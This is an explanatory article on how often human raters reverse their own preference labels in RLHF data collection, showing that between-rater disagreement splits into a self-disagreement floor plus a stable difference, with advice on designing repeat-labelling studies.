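# How often raters reverse their own preference labels, and the limit this sets on agreement

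## What a preference label is and how agreement is measured

A preference label records which of two responses to the same request a person judged better. Companies that build chatbots collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their systems on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, also called annotators or labelers, often disagree about which response is better, partly because they have different tastes or understand the task differently. A rater who sees the same pair again a few days later also sometimes picks the other response.

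### How labels train a model

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. Each ranking produced many preference labels, because four responses form six pairs and nine form 36. OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as a score. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses received higher scores.

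Raters often give a finer answer than "A" or "B". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants saw two responses side by side and chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales like this one and eight-point scales with no tie option. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a two-way label before training, so a strong preference and a near-tie (two responses the rater values almost equally) look the same in the data.

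The usual link between labels and reward scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, presents as the backbone of reward modelling. If the reward model gives the two responses scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% probability of choosing A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. The model therefore allows for conflicting labels, but it has no term for why they conflict. A probability of 73% fits equally well whether 73% of raters would always choose A or every rater would choose A on 73% of occasions.

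### Why teams watch agreement and rewrite instructions

Between-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same label to the same item. Low agreement may mean that the team explained the task badly, and contradictory labels leave the reward model with less to learn. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports substantially better benchmark results from training on verified preferences with clear annotation protocols.

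The instructions can be long, and Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The buyer and the labelling vendor agree on these before work starts. Labels then arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The first weeks are used for calibration, when discovering that raters disagree costs least.

Rewriting the instructions can raise agreement between raters. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, with three expert raters per example. During pilots, some raters flagged questions that the picture could not settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to direct raters towards major errors and omissions, unanimous judgments of whether a response was correct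 rose from 61% to 75%, and the rate of "non-disagreement" on comparisons rose from 63% to 75%. The study reports no repeat judgments, so these increases could reflect raters interpreting the task more similarly, each rater becoming more consistent, or both.

For *Reward Lightning* (2026), a video generation project, annotators independently rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs, discussed their conflicts, and repeated the process until agreement settled. Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis (the research method in which trained readers sort texts into categories), objects to this kind of practice in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. He argues that when coders discuss how to interpret the instructions, their agreement becomes deceptively high and no longer shows that a new group would produce the same data from the written instructions alone. This may not matter much to a team that wants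 one consistent set of labels, but it does matter if the team cites the score as evidence that the instructions are clear.

People who share a good understanding of the task still disagree a lot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, reports that the researchers who designed the task agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts. Random guessing would give 25%.

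### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters each label the same ten pairs.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | A | B | A | B | A | B | B | A | B |
| Rater 2 | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | B | A | B |

They differ on pairs 4 and 7, so their percentage agreement is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Self-agreement, which is how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same item again, is calculated the same way. If the bottom row instead held Rater 1's own answers from a later session, Rater 1's self-agreement would be 80%, with two reversals, meaning repeated judgments in which the rater switched to the other option.

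Two people who flipped coins would also agree on about half of the pairs. A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts this expected agreement. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own overall mix of As and Bs. Both raters in the table chose A five times and B five times, so $P_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

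In another ten pairs, response A always comes from a much better chatbot. Rater 1 chooses A every time and Rater 2 chooses A nine times. Their percentage agreement is 90%, higher than before. But expected agreement is now $1.0 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$, so kappa is 0, which means the raters agree no more often than expected by chance.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgments on one question. Nearly all their answers fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77% and kappa was −0.010. On whether a preference applied to the situation at all, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. The low kappa on the first question means that the data contain too few exceptions to show whether the annotators could agree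 on one. The same effect appears with AI judges. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether responses stuck to their sources, but the agreement coefficient was comparatively low because 86% of the labels were "fully supported".

For two-way preference labels, kappa depends on what "A" stands for. If A is the response on the left of the screen, and the team shuffles the sides, each rater will choose A about half the time. Expected agreement is then close to 50%, kappa is close to twice the percentage agreement minus one, and the two scores rank datasets identically. If the labels for the earlier ten lopsided pairs are recorded by screen position, with the better chatbot on the left in five of them, kappa rises from 0 to 0.8, even though the raters' judgments are unchanged and they still agree on nine pairs.

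Both scores can be criticized. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) fault percentage agreement because it gets harder to achieve as the number of options grows. For Ziegler's four-way choices, correcting for chance with a 25% baseline turns 60% agreement into 0.47. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, which looks much better, but with a 50% baseline the corrected score is 0.45.

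Hayes and Krippendorff also object that kappa computes its baseline from each rater's own habits, so a systematic difference between raters can raise the score. If Rater 1 chose A and Rater 2 chose B on pair 7 of the ten-pair table, as they already do on pair 4, they would still agree on eight pairs, but Rater 1 would lean towards A and Rater 2 towards B. Expected agreement would fall to 0.48 and kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.62. Coefficients that compute the baseline from the raters' pooled choices, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, avoid this fault. The difference is small here, and for most preference data the choice of coefficient matters less than whether the publication also gives the raw percentage agreement and the share of labels in each category.

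### Three sources of disagreement

A user writes to a chatbot: "I just failed my driving test for the third time. What should I do?" Response A offers sympathy, says that many good drivers needed several attempts, and suggests a week off before booking again. Response B gives a plan to get the examiner's fault sheet, take two lessons on the weakest manoeuvre, and book a test date next month. Two raters are instructed to choose the more helpful response. Rater 1 picks A and Rater 2 picks B.

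Two raters may disagree because they want different things. Rater 1 thinks a chatbot should comfort someone who is upset, and Rater 2 finds comfort from a machine hollow. Both understand the task, and no definition of "helpful" will make them value the same response, though instructions could require one of them to set their own view aside.

They may instead have read the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Rater 1 and Rater 2 might have identical tastes and still disagree on this pair because they interpret "helpful" differently. In that case, the obvious remedy is to define the term better.

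Or Rater 2 may have no firm preference between the two, so that he picks B on Monday but would have picked A on Thursday. Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme case in an existing dataset, where one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These were scores on a 100-point scale rather than choices between two responses, and the researchers were looking for inconsistent ratings, so the case shows that a rater can be this inconsistent but not how often it happens. Not every reversal is a mistake. According to the HTA Glossary's entry on *intra-rater reliability*, repeated measurements can differ because the attribute itself is unstable, and a person's taste in chatbot responses may be unstable in this way.

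Differences in taste and reading are stable, meaning they persist when both raters judge the item many times. Differences caused by instability do not persist, but they look the same in a single round of labels. Suppose a large pool of raters each judge the driving-test pair once, and 70% choose the sympathetic response.

| What lies behind the split | Share choosing A | Between-rater agreement | Self-agreement |
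|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always want sympathy, 30% always want a plan | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| 70% always read "helpful" as supportive, 30% as actionable | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| Every rater picks A on 70% of occasions | 70% | 58% | 58% |

In every case, two raters drawn at random both choose A with probability 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. The majority label is also the same. Only the last column differs, and filling it in requires showing raters the pair again.

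A single round with many pairs gives a little more information. If Rater 1 picks the warmer response in 45 of 50 pairs, she probably has a stable preference for warmth, and a statistical model can estimate it. But a disagreement the model doesn't explain could still be either a rater's firm opinion about that pair or a choice the rater would reverse next week.

Repeat judgments are also limited because they don't show how a rater interprets the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat check. To tell whether raters differ in taste or in interpretation, a team has to interview them about how they understood the criteria, or compare how groups of raters respond across many items.

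Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed that between-rater agreement and self-agreement together could suggest why labels vary. Low between-rater agreement with high self-agreement would point to legitimate differences of perspective, while low scores on both would point to an ambiguous or difficult item, or to careless work. To test this, two researchers sorted items from four text-labelling tasks into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. These categories had no significant relation to the agreement scores. But the two researchers agreed only weakly with each other (kappas of 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task), so the test was unreliable and the scheme remains plausible but unconfirmed.

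### Stability and reproducibility

In content analysis, Krippendorff uses "reliability" to cover three properties. Stability is one coder's consistency over time, which self-agreement measures. Psychologists call this test–retest reliability. Replicability, which Hayes and Krippendorff call reproducibility, is whether different coders working independently from the same instructions produce the same data. Between-rater agreement measures this. Accuracy is the match with a trusted standard, which preference labels seldom have. Abercrombie and colleagues use "reliability" only for agreement between raters.

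Krippendorff adds that measures of replicability capture both kinds of failure, a coder's own instability and differences between coders. This is why Hayes and Krippendorff regard reproducibility as the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. If independent raters agree almost perfectly, they must also be stable, so a separate check adds little. This reasoning helps a researcher certify good data, but it is much less useful to a team that has 70% agreement and is redrafting its instructions again, because the combined figure doesn't show which failure caused the disagreement.

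Such a team needs separate figures for the two parts, but few publications report them. Instability is unlikely to be negligible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that when ten participants returned after three days, they favoured the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. How much of the disagreement between raters comes from people who would reverse their own choices, and can clearer instructions reduce it?

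## Why a rater's self-disagreement limits agreement between raters

Suppose a rater could judge the same pair of responses many times with no memory of earlier answers. Let $p_i$ be the share of occasions on which rater $i$ would choose response A. A rater with $p_i = 1$ always chooses A, and a rater with $p_i = 0.5$ is equally likely to choose either response.

If the rater judges the pair twice, a reversal can happen in two ways: A then B, or B then A. Each has probability $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the rater's self-disagreement is

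$$s_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

This is zero for a rater who always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 50% at $p_i = 0.5$. Two different raters, $i$ and $j$, disagree when one chooses A and the other chooses B:

$$d_{ij} = p_i(1-p_j) + p_j(1-p_i)$$

### The decomposition

Multiplying out the second formula gives

$$d_{ij} = p_i + p_j - 2p_ip_j$$

The average of the two raters' self-disagreements is

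$$\frac{s_i+s_j}{2} = p_i(1-p_i) + p_j(1-p_j) = p_i + p_j - p_i^2 - p_j^2$$

Subtracting the average from $d_{ij}$ leaves $p_i^2 - 2p_ip_j + p_j^2$, which is $(p_i-p_j)^2$. Therefore

$$d_{ij} = \underbrace{\frac{s_i+s_j}{2}}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{(p_i-p_j)^2}_{\text{stable difference}}$$

If each label is an independent draw, the chance that two raters disagree about a pair of responses equals the average of their chances of disagreeing with themselves, plus the squared difference between their probabilities of preferring the first response. That square cannot be negative, so the raters' agreement with each other cannot exceed their average self-agreement.

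Suppose Rater 1 chooses A 90% of the time and Rater 2 chooses it 60% of the time. Their self-disagreement rates are 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33. They disagree with each other with probability $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$. Of this 0.42, the raters' own instability accounts for 0.33, and the difference between their rates of choosing A accounts for the remaining $(0.9-0.6)^2 = 0.09$.

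Agreement between two raters cannot exceed the average of their self-agreement rates, but it can exceed the lower of the two. For example, Rater 2, the less consistent rater, agrees with Rater 1 on 58% of occasions but with her own earlier answers on only 52%.

The equation holds for every pair of responses, so it also holds for averages over a dataset. The stable part is then the average of the squared differences, and comparing only how often each rater chooses A overall can miss it completely. If Rater 1 always chooses A on the first five of ten pairs and B on the rest, and Rater 2 always does the opposite, each chooses A half the time. But they disagree on every pair, and all of their disagreement is stable.

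The expected disagreement between two raters drawn at random from a large pool is the average self-disagreement plus twice the variance of $p$ across raters. In the driving-test example, if 70% of raters always choose sympathy and the rest never do, the 42% disagreement comes entirely from the variance (twice 0.21). If every rater chooses sympathy on 70% of occasions, it comes entirely from self-disagreement.

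A team can therefore calculate the stable part of the disagreement by subtracting the reversal rate from the between-rater disagreement rate, without estimating $p$ for any rater or pair.

### Three or more labels

Raters who can also answer "about the same" need one probability for each label. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that rater $i$ gives label $k$, then

$$s_i = 1 - \sum_k p_{ik}^2, \qquad d_{ij} = 1 - \sum_k p_{ik}\,p_{jk}$$

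$$d_{ij} = \frac{s_i+s_j}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_{ik}-p_{jk})^2$$

As before, expanding the square proves this. With two labels, the two squared differences are equal, so half their sum is the earlier $(p_i-p_j)^2$.

Suppose one rater answers "A", "about the same" and "B" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Their self-disagreements are 0.54 and 0.62, which average 0.58. They disagree with each other with probability 0.74. The difference of 0.16 is the stable part, which equals half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities, $(0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/2$.

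*A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) examines an experiment in which volunteer firearms examiners judged whether bullets came from the same gun. The examiners chose from six labels: identification, elimination, three grades of inconclusive, and unsuitable for comparison. The organisers later sent some bullets to the same examiner again, and to other examiners, without revealing that they were repeats.

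| Bullets | Labels | Self-disagreement | Disagreement between examiners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | All six | 21.0% | 32.2% | 11.2 points |
| Same gun | Inconclusives merged | 16.6% | 27.6% | 11.0 points |
| Different guns | All six | 35.3% | 69.1% | 33.8 points |
| Different guns | Inconclusives merged | 16.4% | 45.4% | 29.0 points |

The differences in the last column are approximate, because the two rates come from different rounds of mailings. For bullets from different guns, merging the inconclusive grades more than halves self-disagreement but barely changes the difference between the two rates. Much of the self-disagreement came from examiners switching between inconclusive grades, but examiners also differed persistently from one another about when to give a definite answer. A preference scale with "slightly better" and "much better" could behave the same way,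 so a floor measured on five-point answers should not be compared with disagreement between raters on two-way labels.

### Earlier versions of the result

*Information as Distinctions* (Ellerman, 2013), a paper on the foundations of information theory, proves the equation for any number of labels. If one label is drawn at random from each of two probability distributions, the chance that the labels differ is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance that two draws from the same distribution differ, averaged over the two distributions. The second is half the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give each label. Ellerman identifies this second term with the "Jensen difference" in a 1982 paper by C. R. Rao.

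The formula for self-disagreement is even older. Ellerman traces it to the statistician Corrado Gini, who used it in 1912 to measure diversity. Codebreakers knew the complementary formula, which gives the probability that two draws match. William Friedman wrote about it as the "index of coincidence" in 1922, and Alan Turing called it the "repeat rate" during the Second World War.

The same equation appears in machine learning. Kohavi and Wolpert's *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996) divides a classifier's expected error rate into noise, squared bias and variance. One "rater" here is the true label, which may vary for identical inputs, and the other is the classifier, whose answer depends on its training data. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2012) writes out the formulas. Noise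 is half the probability that two draws of the true label differ. Squared bias is half the sum of the squared differences between the two raters' probabilities for each label. Variance is half the probability that two independently trained copies of the classifier disagree, as *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) makes explicit.

Kohavi and Wolpert also warned that putting observed frequencies into these formulas gives biased estimates. The bias is large when a rater judges each pair only twice. The observed frequency of A is then 0, 0.5 or 1, so $2p(1-p)$ is 0.5 for a pair with a reversal and 0 for any other pair. The average over many pairs is half the true self-disagreement. Counting the reversals directly avoids this bias.

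Laboratories that validate yes-or-no tests use the same two quantities under other names. *Laboratory evaluation of the miniature direct-on-blood PCR nucleic acid lateral flow immunoassay*, a study of a malaria test, measured "accordance" by having one operator test three sets of identical samples on consecutive days, and "concordance" by having five operators each test one set. Some laboratories also check whether concordance is significantly lower than accordance, which would point to stable differences. In *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a grapevine disease, one method gave the same result more than 90% of the time within a laboratory but only 52.1% between laboratories. At least 38 of the 48 points of disagreement between laboratories were therefore stable, a much larger share than among the firearms examiners.

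### What counts as a stable difference

The stable part of the disagreement includes differences in how consistently raters choose a response, even when they favour the same one. Rater 1 and Rater 2 both choose A more often than B, but 9 points of their disagreement count as stable because Rater 1 chooses A more often than Rater 2 does.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, separated noise from differences of opinion in another way. To find out how many people would accept a classifier's decision, such as whether a comment is toxic, they tried to recover each annotator's "primary label", the one the annotator would give most often if they labelled the item repeatedly and attentively without remembering earlier answers. By this standard Rater 1 and Rater 2 have the same opinion, and all 42 points of their disagreement are noise. Two raters with probabilities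 of 0.6 and 0.4 have opposite primary labels, but only 4 of their 52 points of disagreement are stable. A small stable part is therefore weak evidence that raters have the same opinions, especially when many pairs are near-ties.

Gordon and colleagues start from the same formula for self-disagreement and solve it for $p_{\text{flip}}$, the probability that an annotator gives a label other than the primary one:

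$$p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2s}}{2}$$

If every pair is equally difficult, a rater who reverses 32% of labels gives a non-primary label 20% of the time. But a rater who labels 64% of pairs by coin toss and labels the rest consistently also has a 32% reversal rate, and gives a non-primary label 32% of the time. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping items by how much annotators disagree about them and estimating $p_{\text{flip}}$ separately for each group. Subtracting reversals from between-rater disagreement does not require this grouping.

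The floor is also a poor guide to how disagreement between raters will change, because it can fall while that disagreement rises. If the raters with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 moved to 0.9 and 0.1, their self-disagreement would fall from 48% to 18%, but their disagreement with each other would rise from 52% to 82%, since they would more consistently make opposite choices.

Raters who settle their differences may not reach the old floor either. If Rater 1 and Rater 2 both moved to the midpoint of 0.75, they would disagree on 37.5% of occasions, which is above the old floor of 33% because Rater 1 would have become less steady. Ellerman shows that moving to the midpoint always removes exactly half of the stable part of the disagreement. The floor is the amount of today's disagreement that the raters' present instability can explain, and new instructions may change that instability.

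### When the assumptions fail

The subtraction works only if a rater's first and second judgments have nothing in common except the underlying preference, which isn't true when raters remember their earlier answers. Suppose Rater 1 and Rater 2 recognise a quarter of the repeated pairs and copy what they chose before. Their average reversal rate falls from 33% to about 25%, and the estimated stable part of their disagreement rises from 9 to about 17 points. A team would overestimate how much disagreement comes from taste or interpretation.

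Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 56 language-processing publications that reported self-agreement. Fifteen gave too little information to determine how much time passed between a rater's two judgments, and most of the others repeated the items within the same session.

Drift has the opposite effect, making the measured floor too high and the estimated stable part too low. If a rater's probability changes from $p$ to $p'$ between rounds, the decomposition applies to the earlier and later judgments as if they came from two people, so the measured self-disagreement includes an extra $(p-p')^2$. For example, a rater who moves from 0.9 to 0.6 will reverse 42% of the time, although the average self-disagreement within the two rounds is 33%.

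If all raters change their labels in the same way, between-rater agreement can exceed self-agreement. In an extreme case, every rater chooses A in January and B in March, perhaps because the team changed the instructions, so agreement between raters is 100% in each round and self-agreement is zero. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that public events such as the #MeToo movement could shift a whole population's labels in this way. In their experiment, with a two-week gap, 9% of items had relatively high between-rater agreement but low self-agreement. However, each item had only 16 repeat judgments, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so chance could explain many of these cases.

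A longer gap between a rater's two labels gives memory more time to fade and preferences more time to drift, and both raise the reversal rate. Two studies in the review by Abercrombie and colleagues found lower consistency after longer gaps. That result alone doesn't show how much of the drop comes from fading memory and how much from drift.

The two rates must also come from the same items, under the same conditions. For example, suppose two identical raters choose A with probability 0.9 when it appears on the left and 0.5 when it appears on the right. If both see the same layout, and A is on the left half the time, they disagree on 34% of pairs. If the team swaps the sides for the second round, each rater reverses on 50%. Measured agreement is then 66% between raters and 50% within each rater, although neither rater's preferences have changed. Raters who confer before answering can also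 agree with each other more than with themselves, because their judgments are no longer independent.

The floor can also look too high or too low if the pairs chosen for the repeat round are unusually difficult or easy. It also matters which raters complete that round. In the firearms study, 173 examiners returned the first packet, but only 105 stayed long enough to contribute to the repeat figures. If the more careful examiners were more likely to stay, those figures understate the full group's self-disagreement.

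Even when all the assumptions hold, a small sample can put measured between-rater agreement above measured self-agreement.

### Chance-corrected scores and reliability theory

The simple subtraction works for percentages, but it works for chance-corrected coefficients only when every comparison has the same expected agreement. This is roughly true when a team records labels by screen position and shuffles the sides. When expected agreement differs, chance correction can change which score is higher. Suppose a rater has 90% self-agreement on repeat items, and 90% of the labels are A in both rounds. Expected agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0.44. If two raters agree on 80% of a balanced dataset, their kappa is 0.60, which is higher than the self-agreement kappa even though their percentage agreement is lower.

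Agreement above chance is also a very low standard for consistency. The original report on the firearms study described repeatability as satisfactory because most examiners agreed with themselves more often than expected by chance. Dorfman and Valliant reject that conclusion. On bullets from different guns, a quarter of examiners disagreed with themselves about half the time or more.

Chance-corrected scores connect the decomposition to classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology. That theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to data labelling. Its basic model divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, a lasting tendency of the annotator,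 and fluctuations within the same annotator. The lasting tendency applies to all of an annotator's labels, so it doesn't include a firm opinion about one particular pair. The stable part of the decomposition includes both.

Random error weakens the correlation between two measures. If their true scores have correlation $\rho$ and their reliabilities are $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the observed correlation is

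$$r_{xy} = \rho\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{r_{xx}r_{yy}}$. The correction for attenuation estimates $\rho$ by dividing the observed correlation by this limit.

To apply this to preference labels, we can score a choice of the left response as 1 and the right as 0, and assume that each rater chooses each side half the time. A rater's reliability is then twice their self-agreement minus one, which is also the kappa between their two rounds. Likewise, the correlation between two raters is twice their agreement minus one. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows more generally that Cohen's kappa and three related scores are also intraclass correlations, a standard family of reliability measures.

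Suppose two raters each have 80% self-agreement and agree with each other on 74% of pairs. Each has a reliability of 0.6, and their observed correlation is 0.48, so the corrected correlation is $0.48/0.6 = 0.8$. This estimates the correlation, across pairs, between their underlying probabilities of choosing the left response. The decomposition splits their 26% disagreement into a floor of 20%, due to self-disagreement, and a stable part of 6 points.

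When raters differ in consistency, reliability theory sets a tighter limit on their agreement than the average of their self-agreement rates. For example, two raters with self-agreement of 90% and 60% average 75%. Their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so their correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$, which corresponds to 70% agreement. The 5-point gap between the average and this limit reflects an unavoidable stable difference between the raters, because one holds firmer preferences than the other.

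The correction is more sensitive to sampling error when self-agreement is low. If two raters each have 60% self-agreement and agree with each other on 58% of pairs, the corrected correlation is 0.8. If sampling error puts both self-agreement figures at 65%, the corrected correlation falls to 0.53. If it puts them at 55%, the corrected correlation rises to 1.6, which is impossible for a true correlation. The subtraction is less sensitive, because the same errors move the estimated stable part by only 5 percentage points. At 55% self-agreement, however, that estimate is −3 points, which is also impossible.

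## How to run a repeat study

To find out how much of the disagreement between raters comes from raters reversing their own labels, a team needs to measure the reversal rate on the same kind of pairs, with the same raters and under the same conditions. There are few published examples to copy. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, which listed more than 80,000 papers. The search returned 138 papers, and only 56 of them met the criteria for reporting self-agreement from genuine repeat judgments, though many papers in the archive involve no human labelling. More than half of the 56 are about machine translation. The longest stated gap between first and repeat judgments is a year, but 15 papers leave the gap unclear. Papers that explained why they repeated items usually mentioned quality control or annotator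 consistency, and none of them treated the inconsistency as informative beyond that.

### Which pairs and which raters

The repeated pairs should be a random sample from the whole job. Repeating only the pairs that raters disagreed on overstates the floor on disagreement. For example, if 20% of pairs are near-ties with 45% self-disagreement and the rest have 10%, the overall rate is 17%, but repeating only the near-ties would give 45%.

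Choosing pairs for a repeat study because raters disagreed about them exaggerates instability, even when every pair is equally hard. If two raters each choose A 90% of the time on every pair, each will reverse their own label on 18% of all pairs. On a pair they disagreed about, the rater who chose A has a 10% chance of reversing, and the rater who chose B has a 90% chance. The average reversal rate is therefore 50% on the disputed pairs, compared with 11% on the undisputed ones.

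In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts, including some on which their first scores had differed by less than 3 points and others by more than 50. The larger the first disagreement, the more each annotator's own score changed. The second scores also correlated better with each other (0.678) than with either annotator's first scores. Both results could come from how the researchers picked the texts, although a shared change in how the annotators used the scale would look similar. Abercrombie and colleagues also chose items with high original disagreement for their experiment, so their self-agreement figures are not estimates for the full datasets.

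A team that wants more data on hard pairs can repeat a larger share of them, provided it weights each group of pairs by its share of the whole labeling job. It should identify hard pairs without using the labels it plans to repeat, for example by looking for pairs with small differences in reward score.

In a repeat study, the same person must judge each pair twice. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured human consistency by showing each pair in both orders, but gave the two orders to different people to rule out memory. The 20 graduate-level evaluators gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of pairs when the responses came from six models of clearly different ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written all the responses. These rates measure disagreement between raters, including any order effects. They limit how often raters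 could disagree with themselves on average, but don't measure how often they did.

Ideally every rater repeats some pairs. Calling raters back for a separate session loses many of them. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 30 crowdworkers who started completed both rounds. Mixing repeats into the ordinary weekly batches avoids some of this loss. If the team discards careless raters' labels before training, it should discard their repeats by the same rule. Otherwise the floor is measured on a different group of raters from the one that supplied the training labels.

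### How long to wait

Two studies tested how the time between repeat ratings affects consistency. In one, *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), crowdworkers rated how positive or negative English words and phrases were on a nine-point scale. They rated 180 terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The same worker gave a different rating in 37% of cases, and these ratings differed by 1.27 points on average. Inconsistency rose as the time between ratings increased.

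*Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010) studied longer gaps between rounds. Annotators linked the characters of a Chinese sentence to the English words that translate them. The paper measures self-agreement with an F-score, which combines the share of first-round links that also appear in the second round with the share of second-round links that also appear in the first.

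| Gap | Self-agreement (F-score) |
|---|---|
| One week | 98.15% |
| Two weeks | 97.07% |
| One month | 94.51% |

The shortfall from perfect agreement tripled between one week and one month. But the paper does not state how many annotators or sentences these figures cover, so chance could explain part of the trend. The figures are also for word alignment, which follows detailed rules, and preferences between chatbot responses may change at a different rate.

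Radiologists who reread medical images can also remember them from the first reading, so they often wait much longer before the second. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, a review of such studies, considers a gap of seven weeks adequate. *Bringing light to the reading room*, which tested whether room lighting affects the detection of bleeding in brain scans, left more than six months between readings. The gap was this long because readers in a 2011 study had clearly recognised images they had seen shortly before.

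A seven-week gap is longer than a typical six-week labelling contract. After reading the two language studies, Abercrombie and colleagues chose a gap of two weeks. For preference labels, one to two weeks seems a sensible compromise, especially if raters judge hundreds of other pairs in between. If possible, a team should test two gaps, such as three days and two weeks. If the reversal rates are similar, the choice of gap probably matters little, but if the rate is higher after two weeks, the team should report both figures.

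The instructions should stay the same between the two judgments, and raters should not hold calibration discussions during the gap, because the estimate of the floor would count anything they learn as instability. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares labels that people gave to the same texts before and after a long annotation job. That design is useful for studying learning, but it would have this problem if used to estimate the floor.

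### Whether to swap the responses

Counting how often raters choose each screen position cannot establish whether position influences them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. This could be a recency effect, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing the same pair in both orders rules out the latter explanation, because each response then appears once in each position.

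When a repeat swaps the order of the two items in a pair, raters may reverse their preference because of the new order or because their judgments are unstable. In the human tests in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), annotators judged 15 pairs, then judged them again with the order within each pair reversed. The researchers divided the number of biased pairs by 15. Without repeats in the original order, a count like this can include pairs on which the rater would have reversed anyway.

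*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested four AI models as judges. Swapping the order within each pair changed Gemma's choice on 78.8% of pairs and Qwen's on 42.1%. Noise alone cannot produce a rate above 50%, so Gemma must often have chosen by position. Qwen's rate could come from noise or from a milder position bias, and swapped repeats alone are not enough to tell which.

The solution is to repeat half of the pairs in their original order and half with the sides swapped. Let $a$ be the probability that a rater chooses response A when it is on the left, and $b$ the probability when it is on the right. If A starts on the left in half of the pairs, the two reversal rates are

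$$\text{unswapped} = a(1-a) + b(1-b), \qquad \text{swapped} = a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

and the difference between them is

$$\text{swapped} - \text{unswapped} = (a-b)^2$$

This is the earlier decomposition applied to one rater under two layouts instead of two raters. For the position-sensitive rater in the earlier example, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, the order effect is 50% minus 34%, or 16 percentage points.

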